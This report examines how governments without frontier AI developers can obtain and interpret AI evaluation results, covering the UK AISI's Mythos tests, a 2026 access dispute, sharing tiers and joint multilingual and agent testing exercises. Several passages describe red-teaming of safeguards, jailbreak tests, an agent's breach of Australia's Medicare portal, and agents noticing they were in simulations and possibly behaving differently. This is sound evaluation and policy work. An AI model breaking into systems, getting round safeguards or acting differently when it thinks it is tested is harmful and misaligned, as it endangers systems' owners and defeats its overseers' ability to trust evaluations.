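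Neither country could test Mythos or learn much about the unrepaired flaws it had found in other companies' software. AISI's published evaluation covered only cyber attacks, so a health ministry worried about biological weapons had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account. More than 40 of the organisations using Mythos Preview for defence were unnamed, so a ministry could not easily tell whether its hospitals' software suppliers were among them.

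No findings became public before Anthropic's announcement. In April this delay did other governments little harm, because most attackers could not get the model either. It would matter far more with a model that goes on general sale the day it is announced.

### The access dispute of 2026

Anthropic involved AISI again before launching its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models' safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of "only a handful" of organisations to have both models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

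By then Washington had imposed the export controls that made Anthropic switch both models off. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times story, says the FT reported in August that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. According to tbreak's summary of the announcement, Anthropic limited the model to a set of American organisations while it worked with the US government on wider access. On 9 September *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to Byrne that Anthropic had made clear at release that no organisation outside the United States had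 access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

Nobody has confirmed why Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. A British government source told the Financial Times that some officials suspected a request from Washington, but this is one unnamed person describing what others suspected. Anthropic declined to comment. Bloomberg reported, according to NDTV Profit, that the company gave AISI no explanation. British officials also spoke of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. However, the Cabinet Office said on the record in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the same period, which is evidence against a general cut-off at that point.

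The more serious report came on 24 September, when Politico wrote, citing unnamed sources, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior US official, also unnamed, told Politico that "they're American companies and this has been our policy" with every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the earlier British tests, unless American reviewers had gone first each time and the British government had not noticed a delay. Neither company answered ITPro's questions.

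On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He said Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" its access, wording that avoided acknowledging any loss. The Indian Express, which carried the Reuters report, notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss.

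His announcement named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The interruption may have been longer or shorter than the 17 days Cavanaugh and Camilleri give, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

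On 1 December, AISI published its results from Zero Energy, which are evidence that it still had OpenAI's cooperation. AISI tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged, although some of the tests may have taken place after release. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI plans to test other companies' models on the same network, so these results do not show whether Anthropic has resumed full cooperation.

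The December findings need as much care as those from April, because the network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the attack. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Officials in Ottawa had particular reason to check these test conditions, because the Canadian government had recently been the target of an AI-assisted attack, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

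### What an institute should share

Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposed a scheme in 2025 for deciding what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the network. Under this scheme, an institute first asks whether sharing a piece of information would help partners build capacity, increase trust or bring countries closer to agreement. If so, it considers whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable models or cause harm. It then uses the answers to assign the information to one of three tiers.

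| Tier | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share by default | Lessons from running an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, results shared after a model's release |
| "High Trust" | Do not share with the whole network for now, but perhaps with specific trusted allies | Results shared before a model's release, access to an unreleased model, proprietary information, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

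The general standards in a benchmark method, such as which models to test and how to report the results, belong in the top row of the table, as does software like Inspect. The tasks themselves and the techniques that bring out dangerous behaviour need a case-by-case decision on sharing. AISI can safely tell Canada that it attacks safeguards with automated prompts, but the program that produced the anthrax recipe would also help a terrorist.

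Whether testers share a result on a released model depends largely on how detailed the result is and who developed the model. In July, British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot AI was due to let anyone download it. There was little reason to withhold the scores, since attackers would soon have the model and defenders needed to prepare. There would have been more reason to withhold step-by-step records of successful attacks.

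Thurnherr would withhold a pre-release result from the network until the model is released, though an institute could still share it with specific trusted allies. On release day, the same result moves into the middle tier. Staged releases make this rule harder to apply. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to selected companies but not to the public, and it is unclear whether that counts as deployment. AISI published its result within a week anyway. A stricter institute could have withheld the result until the model was available to the public, leaving Canada and Norway with only Anthropic's account.

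The main argument for restriction is that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Thurnherr notes that even a leaked test result can do damage, because competitors or criminals can learn from it which lines of research are worth pursuing. If a partner institute in a third country leaked a developer's secrets, the developer might also punish AISI by withholding its next model, and then nobody outside the United States would have an early warning. American officials also argue, on national security grounds, that they should be able to repair their own systems before others learn what a model can do.

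When AISI shares what it has already tested, its partners can work on something else or repeat an important test to check the result. Thurnherr warns against a "monoculture" in which everybody relies on one set of methods. Developers also benefit if institutes agree on how to test, because they then face fewer conflicting demands. Chatham House says that most decision-makers lack the data, tools and contacts to prepare for a crisis, and that keeping them ignorant of what the models can do makes preparing harder.

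The case for secrecy is strong for the model itself and for working attack methods. It is much weaker for a brief warning such as "expect attackers to exploit known flaws within days", which is of almost no use to a criminal but helps a Norwegian hospital decide what to do first. The head start that the US argues for also leaves allied governments exposed while US agencies finish their reviews, because the allies run much of the same software. A delay of a few days may be reasonable to avoid leaks, but an open-ended one is hard to justify to an ally.

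Thurnherr asked what the institutes that hold the information would gain by sharing it. Her tests don't include how badly another government needs a result. She counted Britain among the countries with privileged access, but warned that it might lose this advantage. If the Politico report is right, the White House treated unreleased models in September 2026 as too sensitive even for Britain, its closest testing partner, and Britain briefly lacked access, like the countries it was supposed to inform.

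### Other routes to the newest models

A government can also negotiate with a developer directly, without going through AISI. By early June, according to Chatham House, OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with a limited release, and the EU said that Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos after talks. Anthropic had also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. But the EU has a large market and a regulator that developers have to deal with, and countries such as Peru or Kenya would have less to offer.

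Permission to use a model is also different from permission to evaluate it. A cyber agency that uses a model to look for vulnerabilities in its own network will learn something about the model, but it will not necessarily get a version without safeguards, the time to run hundreds of attempts or the right to publish. OpenAI has offered some partner countries wider benefits, such as nationwide chatbot access in the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House doubts that such partnerships would guarantee a country access to the most advanced models in a crisis.

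Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, as part of a broader strategy that includes open models and basic cyber security. A company's guarantee would be useful if the company changed its mind about access, but it would not have helped in June, when the company's own government gave the order. A government that wants protection against such an order needs an agreement with Washington.

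Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up to give selected defenders access to Mythos, works through companies instead. It started in April with 12 partners, mainly American technology firms and banks, and more than 40 other organisations. In early June, Anthropic expanded it to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Governments outside the project can benefit without learning anything about the model. If a software company in Glasswing finds and fixes a flaw, a hospital in Bergen is safer once it installs the update.

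The foreign members' access soon proved fragile. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 through Glasswing in collaboration with the US government and planned to widen access, but the export controls came within days. When the government lifted them on 30 June, Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which the government had approved four days earlier. Mythos 5.1 then went only to Americans. A bank in Frankfurt that had reorganised its security work around Mythos would have had to use an older model or switch to a competitor's.

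Norway took a different approach on 12 November, when its digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a statement with Narayan in Oslo. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the ministers commit to "explore" cooperation between AISI and its partner, AI Norway. The two bodies would share best practices in security, testing and evaluation, partly through the countries' cyber security agencies, and exchange knowledge of advanced systems' capabilities and risks. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations and does not mention access to models or to unpublished results.

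Under Thurnherr's scheme, AISI should share best practices by default anyway, while knowledge of capabilities and risks could mean anything from a seminar on published work to a confidential warning. Norway will probably benefit, but modestly. When AISI publishes its next result, officials in Oslo should be able to ask someone whether the test conditions resemble their own networks, which parts of the finding are solid, and what to tell the power companies. But they would hear about a dangerous model before its announcement only if the developer gave it to AISI, the agreement with that developer allowed disclosure, and Washington did not object.

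## National AI safety institutes in countries without a frontier developer

A ministry can make better use of foreign test results if someone in its government can work out how they apply at home. Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, India and Switzerland have all set up an AI safety institute or a similar body, according to Schwab and colleagues. None of these bodies has legal power over a developer, so much of their value depends on how well they inform their governments.

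### From technical work to advice

An institute has to hire people and buy computers before it can test anything. Planning papers that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe an early stage in which the institute would hire staff, buy equipment and set up a testing capability. It would finish its technical hiring and put that capability into operation later.

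Pay and rank affect who applies. Australia advertised the top job at its AI safety institute at Band 1, the lowest of three senior executive grades (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *General Manager AI Safety Institute SES Band 1*). The job went to Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led AI work in the air force. Pralle, Frei and colleagues discuss turning the German institute into a company owned by the federal government, partly for flexibility on pay (*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026).

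The staff then choose which risks to study, and a small team can cover only a few. Conroy plans to work on immediate harms to Australians, especially the most vulnerable, and on risks from the most advanced models, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The German government chose to start with security and safety questions about advanced models and widen the remit later. Policy proposals in Germany would also cover chemical, biological and nuclear risks and the loss of control over AI systems.

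An institute without early access can test a closed model through the developer's public service, as any customer could. The safeguards stay on, and the developer may change the model between tests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can be run on the institute's own computers. The institute can then keep the version fixed, try to remove the safeguards and repeat the test as often as its budget allows, usually without asking the developer.

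Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about medicines in two national languages. The national AI safety institute would first ask which decision the test should inform. It would then write questions with known answers in both languages, put them to the exact version being offered to the ministry, and score the replies. Another language model often does the scoring, so people need to check a sample of its scores. The ministry needs a recommendation, such as launching the service in one language and keeping a pharmacist on duty for the other.

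Governments organise briefings from their institutes in different ways. The German proposals would have the institute write regular assessments for all federal departments. Australia's institute is a hub for the whole government, and its tasks include recommending changes to the law, according to Gadens' *Australia launches AI Safety Institute and releases National AI Plan*. Canada's institute advises evaluators to report in different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments, and to the developer, who needs to know exactly what went wrong.

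### Eight countries compared

The entries on powers, and those on model access in Canada and Japan, come from a survey by Schwab and colleagues that closed on 30 July 2026. The Australian budget comes from AAP's newswire report *AI on a budget*. A dash marks information that was not checked and may well be public.

| Country | Founded | Budget | Staff | Parent body | Legal powers | Model access | Output |
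|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | – | – | – | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | No enforcement powers | By agreement with developers | Guidance on reporting test results |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, launched early 2026 | A$29.9 million over four years | – | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | No enforcement powers; separate regulator planned | – | Contribution to shared guidance on automated tests |
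| Singapore | – | – | – | – | No enforcement powers | – | Guidance for testers of AI systems |
| Japan | – | – | – | – | No enforcement powers | By agreement with developers | – |
| South Korea | – | – | – | – | No enforcement powers | – | Work with Canada on test methods, agreed July 2026 |
| France | – | – | – | – | No enforcement powers | – | Guidance on what evaluators should prioritise |
| India | – | – | – | – | No enforcement powers | – | – |
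| Kenya | No institute in the survey | – | – | – | A bill would create a commissioner with enforcement powers | – | – |

Kenya belongs to the international network of institutes, even though the survey lists no Kenyan evaluation body. A Kenyan bill would let a regulator accredit AI auditors, but parliament has not passed it. Singapore's government has committed to testing frontier models and publishes testing toolkits that name specific technical attacks. Neither Singapore nor India requires anyone to use the methods it publishes.

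The EU combines evaluation and enforcement in one organisation, the AI Office. The office's safety unit contributed to the same series of guidance for evaluators as the Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes. If the unit finds a worrying result, the office can follow it up by demanding information and imposing fines. The European Commission has also promised to fund a European evaluation capacity by 2027.

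Norway's government named AI Norway as the British institute's partner in their November agreement. AI Norway may gain a wider audience next year. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that the safety of the most advanced models will be Norway's main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. The group's eight countries could share a few specialists who follow foreign test results, which would cost less than eight separate teams.

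### Australia

In November 2025 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) announced an institute that would carry out technical assessments, work with foreign partners and publish research. According to iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies*, the government also wanted the institute to ensure that AI companies obeyed Australian law, but did not explain how. The newsletter article *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* described the institute before its launch as a body inside government with "no real powers". By then the government had dropped its plans for an AI act and an independent regulator.

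Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, said in an interview released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that the institute would be "in the heart of government", inside his department in Canberra. A submission to Ayres that the department later released (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) reported that the first elements of two monitoring functions already existed, one that would watch for risks from new models and another for harm to Australians.

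On 24 July 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced new guidance in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Institutes from several countries, including this one, contributed to the guidance. It covers tests that a computer can repeat and score, and explains how to choose a test, adjust the model's settings fairly, keep records and look for errors.

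The department recommended the guidance to outside evaluators, including those who assess models for governments, but did not say that any Australian agency had to follow it. The guidance also does not cover tests of agents. Five weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal, though nobody in Australia knew about it yet.

The breach also shows how little the institute's position in government helped it. Information Age reports that on 18 September, the day before the institute heard about the breach, officials sent their minister a written submission saying it had no regulatory implications. Once Conroy knew, she quickly contacted the affected agency's security chief.

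Less than eight weeks after that submission, the government announced a new regulator because of the breach. The officials had correctly judged the damage to be minor, but they had missed what the breach meant for policy, which an AI specialist would probably have spotted.

The government's November plans would give the institute a larger role, carrying out the independent safety assessments. The new standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The review is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's advice influenced this decision.

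Its existing budget looks small for the job. It averages about A$7.5 million a year over four years, and only A$3.5 million fell in the year senators questioned Ayres about the funding. After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come from. The government would need to answer that before the law takes effect, because a company could comply with an assessment that was too weak to find problems.

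### Canada

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, Canada's institute advises evaluators on how to report a test so that officials can use it. The institute asks them to state the test's purpose, the exact model version and settings, the method, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. It also asks them to say which languages they used, because the choice of language and writing style can determine the result.

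The most useful part for a reader without technical training is the explanation of how chance affects test scores. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might do a little better or worse on 100 similar questions. The institute calculates a likely range of 74% to 89%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so a rival model that scores 87% may be no better.

The same reasoning applies to the British tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The first version completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six of ten. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that reproduces the Canadian figures, puts the first version's success rate between about 11% and 60% and the newer version's between about 31% and 83%. Ten attempts per version are too few to justify telling an official that the model's success rate doubled in a month. The newer version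 also completed a simulated industrial attack that the older one had failed to complete, so some improvement is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

The department that houses the institute published this advice for readers including policymakers and regulators. The advice does not name any Canadian ministry that had asked for it or would apply it to a purchase. A department could easily apply it when buying AI systems by requiring bidders to supply the listed information with any test result they quote.

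The government has since expanded the institute's work with partners abroad. In July 2026 it agreed to exchange test methods and tools with its Korean counterpart. In October Britain and Canada renewed their partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans to share more information, including sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The intelligence channel may matter most to Canadian officials, because members of the wider network have promised to share results only where they think it appropriate.

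The institute has fewer ways to get results at home. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country divides the work between one body that runs academic research programmes and another that does research for the government. The National Research Council had recently advertised for a team to evaluate frontier models. The expert did not expect general AI regulation to follow, and said Canada's voluntary code mattered little because the main frontier developers had not signed it. Schwab and colleagues say the institute has a new name, but the government's announcements in July and October still called it the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

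### Expertise and authority in twenty jurisdictions

Australia and Canada fit a wider pattern. In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched official texts from twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI. Five researchers looked for four functions: assessing serious risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a function as absent only after finishing a predefined search, and an outside expert reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

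A review of twenty jurisdictions found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, containing 382 provisions. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten of the jurisdictions have none. The binding share is lower for testing and verification, at six of 136 provisions. Only two of the six, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's framework law, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. Ninety of the 136 allow the organisation responsible for a model or system to check it itself.

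The survey also lists 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Almost four in five existed before they began working on general-purpose AI. That can be useful, since a bank supervisor, for example, already knows the banks and can act against them. But the bodies with technical knowledge of AI are mostly different ones. Governments created 31 of the 144 specifically for AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and the Kenyan commissioner, whose office exists only in a bill.

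Eleven jurisdictions, including Britain and the EU, have a body that evaluates AI. Only the EU's body can act on its findings. None of the eleven is responsible for monitoring for breaches of AI prohibitions, even where it would have the skills to do so.

These figures describe legal texts, so they are weak evidence of how well a body works. They do not measure budgets or technical ability, and they exclude defence and national security, where some institutes have their closest government contacts. They also count each section of a document as one provision, regardless of its importance. Some guidance has more force than its legal form suggests. For example, a bank in the Emirates risks losing its licence if it ignores the central bank's non-binding guidance on AI.

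### Would legal powers help an institute?

The usual argument for an institute without regulatory powers is that developers will be more open with people who cannot punish them. Pralle and colleagues report that German interest groups made this argument and wanted the new institute to be clearly separate from the cyber security office and the Federal Network Agency, both of which regulate. The government agreed that the institute should not regulate. But it built the first version from existing teams at those two agencies, so developers may be sharing confidential information with colleagues of their regulators.

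Myuhng-Joo Kim, the head of South Korea's institute, similarly said that it sees itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026).

The evidence for this argument is thin. Britain's institute has no power over developers and has tested models that almost no other foreign government received. But it is also large and skilled, and developers may value its tests for that reason. Its lack of powers did not protect it in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American companies to hold back new models.

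The EU is the only counter-example among the evaluation bodies in the survey. Its AI Office can fine companies, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still offered the EU access to advanced models, perhaps because its market is large. If a small country threatened a fine, the company might launch its next model elsewhere.

The lack of powers does more obvious harm after a test. If an institute finds that a chatbot in a benefits office gives dangerous advice, it cannot force the developer to fix the model or the office to stop using it. But the benefits office can cancel its contract, and a financial supervisor can take action against a bank that uses the same model. A government could require these bodies to state within a fixed time what they will do about the institute's findings. This would give the institute some influence at home without any power over developers, although a company that lost contracts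 because of the institute's findings might become less cooperative.

Australia's plan goes further by linking the institute's assessments to a regulator with penalties. This should help the institute get access, but companies may treat every conversation with it as part of an investigation. India has tried to avoid that problem in incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues note that its guidelines deliberately separate the national database of AI incidents from any threat of punishment. Australia is exploring legal protection for companies that report promptly, which could serve the same purpose, especially if it also covered what they tell the institute.

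### Is a small institute worth the money?

Small institutes look wasteful if they repeat work that a richer one has already done. AAP puts the British institute's budget at A$120 million a year, about sixteen times the Australian institute's average annual budget. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the British figure as about £66 million, which is roughly consistent. Britain's testers needed five months to build one simulated company network. An Australian team that tried to copy it would use up a large part of its budget and learn little that the British institute could not tell it.

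Extra tests also take up developers' time. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American institutes use different methods, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. If twenty governments each demanded their own version of the same test, companies would have a reasonable excuse to turn most of them down.

A small institute has a strong reason not to copy frontier tests, but it can do useful work that richer institutes have little reason to do. A Kenyan ministry can learn little about a model's behaviour in Swahili from a British test of whether it refuses dangerous requests in English. Kenyan testers could write a few hundred realistic questions, including ones that mix languages the way people there do, and run them on the models that local clinics and schools are considering. Much of this would need only ordinary access to released models.

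The Australian institute could also test the security of domestic infrastructure. It could work with Services Australia to build a safe copy of a system like the Medicare portal and see whether a downloadable model can break in. A foreign institute would not know which systems matter most, and the Australian government would be reluctant to share the details.

Some repetition between institutes is also useful. Once test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores then no longer predict how a model will handle new questions. Canada's institute argues that impartial bodies such as the network's members are well placed to keep private sets of questions for this reason. If a dozen small institutes each had their own secret questions, it would be harder for a model to score well because it had already seen the answers.

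Most of all, a small institute can explain foreign results to its own government. One person with statistical training could have warned ministers that the Mythos figures came from ten attempts, or that the simulated network had no defenders. That person would also know whom to call in London. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that the two countries agreed in May 2026 to share research and exchange staff. Such exchanges work better if the smaller partner has staff who can use what they learn.

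Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argues for spending up to A$100 million a year on the Australian institute, mainly so that the country can lead a growing industry. That would bring the institute's budget close to that of its British counterpart and let it build difficult tests of its own. It would still depend on foreign companies for access to unreleased models, at least until the planned law took effect. A government with a few million to spend should start with a small team that reads foreign results closely and tests released models in local conditions. It should also require its departments to tell that team when something goes wrong. This would cost very little, and it would have brought the Australian institute into the Medicare case several days earlier.

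## Joint testing and shared methods among the institutes

Ten governments pool part of their work on AI evaluation through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members have published three joint testing exercises and a guide to automated evaluation. The exercises were mainly about testing methods and exposed many ways a test score can mislead an official who relies on it.

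### Members, method and a new name

The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and have since met alongside research conferences, where they can also talk to academics and companies. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they discussed what they agreed on and what was unsettled. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists five open questions and eight points of agreement, including that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings of an evaluation report. Britain, as coordinator, then led work on detailed guidance, while the Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes each wrote about one of the open questions.

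Until the San Diego meeting, the group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the group's changing priorities and the need for testing to keep pace with the technology. It also stresses that public trust is vital to AI adoption.

Washington gave a more openly national reason for taking part. NIST, which houses the American institute, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it wanted technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It promised to keep advocating for US interests as the Network's discussions continued. Other members have interests too, and American methods may still be good. But a government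 without a frontier developer should not expect the American institute to share findings that Washington would rather keep private.

Outside observers had doubts about the two leading members before the name changed. Eight days after the San Francisco meeting, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether cooperation might suffer, citing concerns about the American institute's future and Britain's apparent move away from requiring developers to hand over models for testing.

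By the end of 2025, the British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint exercise published after July 2025, and in 2026 the Network's members concentrated on guidance for outside evaluators. That guidance is mostly about measuring what models can do and leaves out tests of their safeguards. The Network's work has changed less than its new name suggests, though, because the organisers of the earlier exercises also cared more about methods than results.

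### November 2024: one model, three scores

In the pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used school maths problems, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, and a test in fourteen languages.

The maths scores differed by more than five percentage points, although all three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the American score was 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the teams shared their code and read the transcripts together to find out why. The difference came from how their software extracted the final answer from the model's reply and from limits on the reply's length. Once the teams had fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose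 to 96.2%. An official who saw only the first scores might have thought that Singapore had tested a weaker model.

On the reading test, the gap had a different cause. The institutes used the F1 score, which combines precision (how much of what the model gives is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The American team scored 82.7%, Singapore's 77.5% and Britain's 73.3%. The Americans spent extra time refining their instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other teams gave it only basic instructions. None of these scores is wrong, but the lower ones are more relevant to a ministry whose staff will type short, careless requests.

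Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered its performance in the other languages.

### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore's institute led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards hold outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaking. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in total, though some languages got only part of the set.

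Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan also ran its own tests in Japanese, and Australia ran its own in Mandarin. A third model judged each answer acceptable or unacceptable. People fluent in the language then checked the answers, and their verdict overrode the model's if they disagreed. Kenya's institute checked the Kiswahili answers, for example, and Canada's checked those in Cantonese and Farsi.

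Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages. The institutes did not disclose which model got which score, so a ministry could not use the results to choose between Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

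The notes on individual languages are more useful because they show what went wrong. Canada's annotator judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and found that some prompts no longer made sense. One prompt assumed that T.S. Eliot's work was still under copyright, but in Canada the copyright had expired. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. The French team found that a model passed a test of obedience only because it misread a coded question and never reached the topic it was supposed to avoid. A weak model can therefore look safe in a language it barely understands, and its safety score may fall as it gets better at the language.

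### One test, two languages, two scorers

The Japanese results show how a judge model can distort a comparison between languages. Testers gave one of the models 400 prompts in Japanese. The judge marked 41 of the answers as unacceptable, or about 10%. Human annotators marked 81, or about 20%, including all 41 that the judge had marked, so the judge missed almost half of the unacceptable answers. Across the whole exercise, the most common cause of such disagreements was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

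If the judge had also flagged 41 of 400 answers to the same prompts in English, a report based only on the judge's scores would describe the model as equally safe in both languages.

In the real exercise, humans and the judge disagreed on no more than 5% of the English answers. At that rate, human annotators would change at most 20 of the judge's verdicts here. Even if every change counted against the model, they would find 61 unacceptable answers in English, or about 15%, compared with 20% in Japanese. The model would therefore be less safe in Japanese by at least about five percentage points, but the judge's verdicts would not show this because it missed more of the bad answers in Japanese than in English. If it had missed half of the bad answers in both languages, the official would have underestimated the danger but correctly concluded that the model was equally safe in both.

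Human scores are also imperfect. The Japanese annotators knew which model they were scoring and could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their scores. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer.

Some newer comparisons still use only a judge. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small downloadable model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The judge found no unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili. By the Wilson formula, the likely range is 0% to 5% for English and about 5.5% to 20% for Swahili, so chance alone probably does not explain the gap. But in the Network's exercise, Kenyan annotators found that a different judge had marked some safe Swahili answers as unsafe. If the new judge made the same mistake a few times, the real gap would be much smaller.

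### July 2025: agents

The latest published exercise tested agents, which can do harm through their actions as well as their words. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyber attacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both sets of tests. The United States did not take part, although the cyber testers used software its institute had written.

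To test for fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others contained a trap, such as a request to post some tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Two judge models and human annotators scored everything the agents did, including their intermediate steps.

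The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by being unable to work the tools. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore doesn't measure how often agents behaved dangerously, and an official would need separate figures for danger and incompetence.

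The judges did worse than in the earlier exercise. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than the annotators, but stricter in Mandarin.

Translation itself caused errors. The translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, so they may have behaved differently than they would in real use.

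In the cyber tests, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles from two public collections. They normally allowed ten attempts at each puzzle and changed one setting at a time to measure its effect. The choice of collection had by far the largest effect, while changing the instructions made no significant difference. Estimates from ten attempts were hardly more certain than estimates from five, which is useful for an institute with little money to know.

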